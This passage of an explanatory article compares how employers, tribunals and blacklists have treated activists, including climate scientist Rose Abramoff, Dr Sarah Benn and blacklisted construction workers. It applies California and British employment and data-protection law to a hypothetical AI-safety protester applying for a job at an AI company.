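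The employer has to consider at least how serious the offence was, how much time has passed and what the job involves, according to a version of the bill on LegiScan. It must then tell the applicant about its preliminary decision. She has at least five business days to reply, and another five if she asks for them, according to the National Law Review. In its final notice, the employer must explain how she can challenge the decision or complain to the state's Civil Rights Department.

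In California, employers generally can't count an arrest that didn't lead to a conviction against an applicant, although they may ask about an arrest for which she is awaiting trial. Britain has no equivalent of California's individual assessment, but in England and Wales the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 allows people not to disclose most minor convictions after a set period. For a short jail term, that period ends a year after the sentence does.

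Neither US nor British law protects threats. A California employer can seek a restraining order against someone who makes a credible threat of violence against its staff, even if that person has not been convicted. In Britain, a belief that it is right to attack AI researchers would fail Grainger's fifth condition, which excludes beliefs that conflict with the fundamental rights of others.

### Grants, events and volunteer roles

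Most of these protections don't apply to grant applicants. A private funder can generally refuse to pay for a campaigner's research because it dislikes her protests, and it doesn't have to give a reason. Volunteers also have less protection than staff. In 2012 the UK Supreme Court held that the rules against discrimination in employment didn't cover an unpaid adviser at a Citizens Advice Bureau.

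Britain's Equality Act also applies to services offered to the public, so it partly covers conferences. An organiser could be breaking the law by refusing to sell someone a ticket because of a protected belief, but almost certainly not by refusing because that person had stormed the stage the year before.

Otherwise, an organisation's own rules are often the only safeguard. The American Geophysical Union, an association of earth and space scientists, says that a senior member of staff checks whether a complaint falls under its ethics policy, a committee investigates, and the board decides, with a chance to appeal. In December 2022, however, it removed two scientists' research from its conference before any investigation had finished.

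### A scientist, a doctor and a secret file

The two scientists were Rose Abramoff, who studied soil carbon at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and Peter Kalmus of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Just before a lunchtime session at the Union's meeting in Chicago, they walked on stage in front of more than 1,000 people with a banner reading "Out of the lab & into the streets" and urged their colleagues to act on climate change. One of the session's speakers told HEATED that the protest lasted about 15 seconds (*What really happened at AGU?*).

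The Union expelled them from the meeting, withdrew their research and opened a misconduct inquiry. On January 3, 2023, Oak Ridge fired Abramoff. In an essay that ZNetwork reposted from *The New York Times*, she wrote that the lab said it fired her for misusing government resources, by doing something personal on a work trip, and for breaking its code of business ethics. The previous year, after she chained herself to a White House gate, managers had told her to make clear that she spoke only for herself. She said she had followed that instruction and that neither scientist named an employer on stage.

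It is unclear who told the lab. Abramoff said a Union official had threatened to contact the scientists' employers, and Senator Markey's office wrote in a letter that the Union had "reportedly" complained to both employers. A source told HEATED that the tip came from a colleague at Oak Ridge.

The Union later reinstated both scientists' research, after more than 1,200 of its members signed a letter of protest and its ethics committee invited the two to defend themselves, according to Sierra Club's *Meet Rose Abramoff, Climate Scientist Turned Climate Activist*. A year after the expulsion, they spoke on a panel at the same conference about the Union's links with the fossil fuel industry. There is no report that Oak Ridge held a hearing or reconsidered. Abramoff found other work, and in 2025 she joined the University of Maine, where she is an assistant professor of forest science, according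 to University of Maine's *Rose Abramoff*.

Oak Ridge had a fair point about the work trip, since taxpayers had paid for her to go to Chicago to present research. But that justified a reprimand or a bill for the fare much better than it justified dismissal. Kalmus did the same thing on the same stage and still had his job when HEATED interviewed him.

Sarah Benn had been a family doctor in Britain for over 30 years when she gave up clinical practice in 2022 and joined Just Stop Oil's protests at the Kingsbury oil terminal in Warwickshire. A court order banned protests there, and she broke it three times that year, once just by standing on a grass verge with a placard. The third time, a judge sent her to jail for 32 days.

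In 2024 a tribunal suspended Dr Sarah Benn from the medical register for five months, with a review at the end. She appealed and lost. In *Dr Sarah Benn v General Medical Council* (2025), the High Court held that she had been entitled to campaign, and even to use her standing as a doctor to win support, but not to rely on the public's special trust in doctors while repeatedly defying a court. The judge also gave weight to her stated intention to carry on.

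BBC's *Retired GP suspended after animal rights demos* reported that a second tribunal suspended her for 12 months in June 2025, after a court convicted her of criminal damage at an animal rights protest. She had sprayed chalk on the gates and wall of a company involved in animal testing. A third panel added another 12 months in June 2026, according to BBC's *GP's suspension extended for a year over protests*. Her three suspensions total 29 months.

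Ireland (2026), in *Climate activist GP has suspension extended as position 'unchanged'*, notes that nobody has ever raised a concern about how Benn, the suspended GP, treats patients. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, objects to sanctions like hers and says that doctors' peaceful protests have "no bearing on their ability to practise medicine". Benn told the panel that her position would never change and that she would stop paying her registration fee.

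The construction workers on the Consulting Association's blacklist had no hearing. The association kept secret files on more than 3,000 people, and building companies paid it to check the names of job applicants. The files recorded union activity, political views and complaints about safety on building sites, and some of the information was little more than gossip. In March 2009 Britain's data protection regulator reported that 40 construction companies had subscribed. A court fined the man who ran the database £5,000 for a data protection offence, according to theHRDIRECTOR's *Regulations in force outlawing union blacklisting*. In 2016 several of Britain's largest builders apologised in the High Court and paid compensation to hundreds of workers.

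Barrow's *The Employment Relations Act 1999 (blacklists) regulations 2010* describes how one of the association's predecessors, the Economic League, let employers check applicants' political opinions as well as their union membership.

The government responded to the construction scandal with *The Employment Relations Act 1999 (Blacklists) Regulations 2010*, which ban lists of union members and activists compiled to help employers discriminate. Workers can complain to a tribunal if an employer rejects them because of such a list, and can ask a court for damages or an order to stop its use. According to Brightmine's *Strengthening of blacklisting protections*, the government plans to widen the ban from 2027 to cover lists created by predictive software and lists that employers misuse, whatever their original purpose.

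But the ban covers only union membership and union activities. If British AI companies kept a shared list of people who had marched with PauseAI, the 2010 regulations wouldn't apply. Data protection law probably would, since it gives political opinions and philosophical beliefs extra protection. An earlier version of that law led to the £5,000 fine in the Consulting Association case. Fines can now reach £17.5 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

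| | Abramoff | Benn | Construction workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The lab gave her its reasons, but there is no report of a hearing | Tribunal hearings with published reasons | Secret |
| Evidence | She agreed that she had protested | She admitted breaking the court order | Often hearsay that nobody tested |
| Relevance to the job | She protested on a work trip | She used her standing as a doctor, but posed no known risk to patients | Usually none |
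| Length | She lost one job for good | Five months, then 12, then another 12 | No end date |
| Appeal | None reported at the lab | To the High Court | None, because the workers didn't know |

The blacklist was by far the worst of the three, mainly because it was secret. Benn and Abramoff at least knew what they had to answer, but a bricklayer whose file confused him with someone else could go years without work and never learn why.

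Benn had by far the fairest process, yet she has had a harder time than Abramoff returning to her profession. Her suspension has a fixed term, but panels keep renewing it because she won't say she was wrong, which makes it close to indefinite for someone who acted on conscience. A panel could have asked only whether she would obey court orders in future, although she had said she couldn't guarantee it. Oak Ridge treated Abramoff more abruptly, but it controlled only its own jobs, so she could apply to any other laboratory.

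AI researchers don't have a professional register like the one Benn was suspended from, so nobody has the authority to bar a campaigner from AI work "in any capacity", as one forum commenter wanted for Sam Kirchner. Employers could impose such a ban only by sharing names, much as the construction companies did. The High Court's argument about trust is also hard to apply to most AI jobs, since the public doesn't place special trust in programmers. It might apply to someone who certifies for a government that a model is safe.

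### An applicant who once blocked the door

Suppose a software engineer sat in front of an AI company's San Francisco office three years ago and refused to move. She hurt nobody and damaged nothing. A jury convicted her of trespass, as another jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn in June 2026. The engineer spent a week in jail. She still thinks frontier AI development should stop, but she has decided she would be more useful testing models, so she applies to the same company.

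At the interview, the company can ask whether she would do the work, keep its secrets and follow its security rules, but it can't ask about convictions. Its guards may remember her, but the Fair Chance Act forbids employers to consider even a conviction they already know about until they have made an offer. In practice, a manager who recognised her name could reject her at this stage and say that someone else was better qualified, and she would have trouble proving otherwise.

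If the company makes her an offer, it can then weigh the conviction. Trespass is a minor offence, three years is a fairly long time, and California's rules also direct employers to consider whether anyone suffered harm and whether it was permanent. All of this favours her. The company's best argument is that she would need a badge for the building she once obstructed, which is a much more direct connection than any other employer could claim.

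How much the conviction matters depends on the job. It is closely related to building security and only weakly related to writing documentation from home. Testing models in the office falls between the two, and for that job the applicant's plans matter more than her record. The conviction is a poor reason to withdraw the offer if she says she won't obstruct the company while she works for it. If she says she would do it again next month, the company can refuse her for that, because it would be objecting to her plans to disrupt its business, not to her politics.

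A court order may keep some activists out of certain AI jobs. Kaufmyn's sentence included an order to stay away from OpenAI's headquarters, and nobody under such an order could work there until it ended or the court changed it.

Some companies would worry more about sabotage, since a safety tester might have access to an unreleased model. But a person who announces a protest, sits down in front of cameras and waits for the police has shown little inclination or ability to do wrong in secret. The company should have controls that stop any single employee from stealing or damaging a model, and it needs them equally for staff who have never protested.

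In London, the law would give the same applicant less protection over her conviction, unless enough time had passed that she no longer had to disclose it. She could argue that the company had rejected her for her belief. The company would reply that it objected to the blockade, and the High Court accepted a similar distinction when it held that Benn was before the tribunal for her conduct and not her beliefs. The applicant's case would be much stronger if the company had hired other people with trespass convictions, or if an email turned up calling her a doomer.

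If the company refuses her, somebody who wasn't locked in or out that day should consider her reply. The company should also tell her when she could apply again, although California law doesn't require it to. Passing her name to competitors would bar her from most of the industry because of one employer's judgement about one building.
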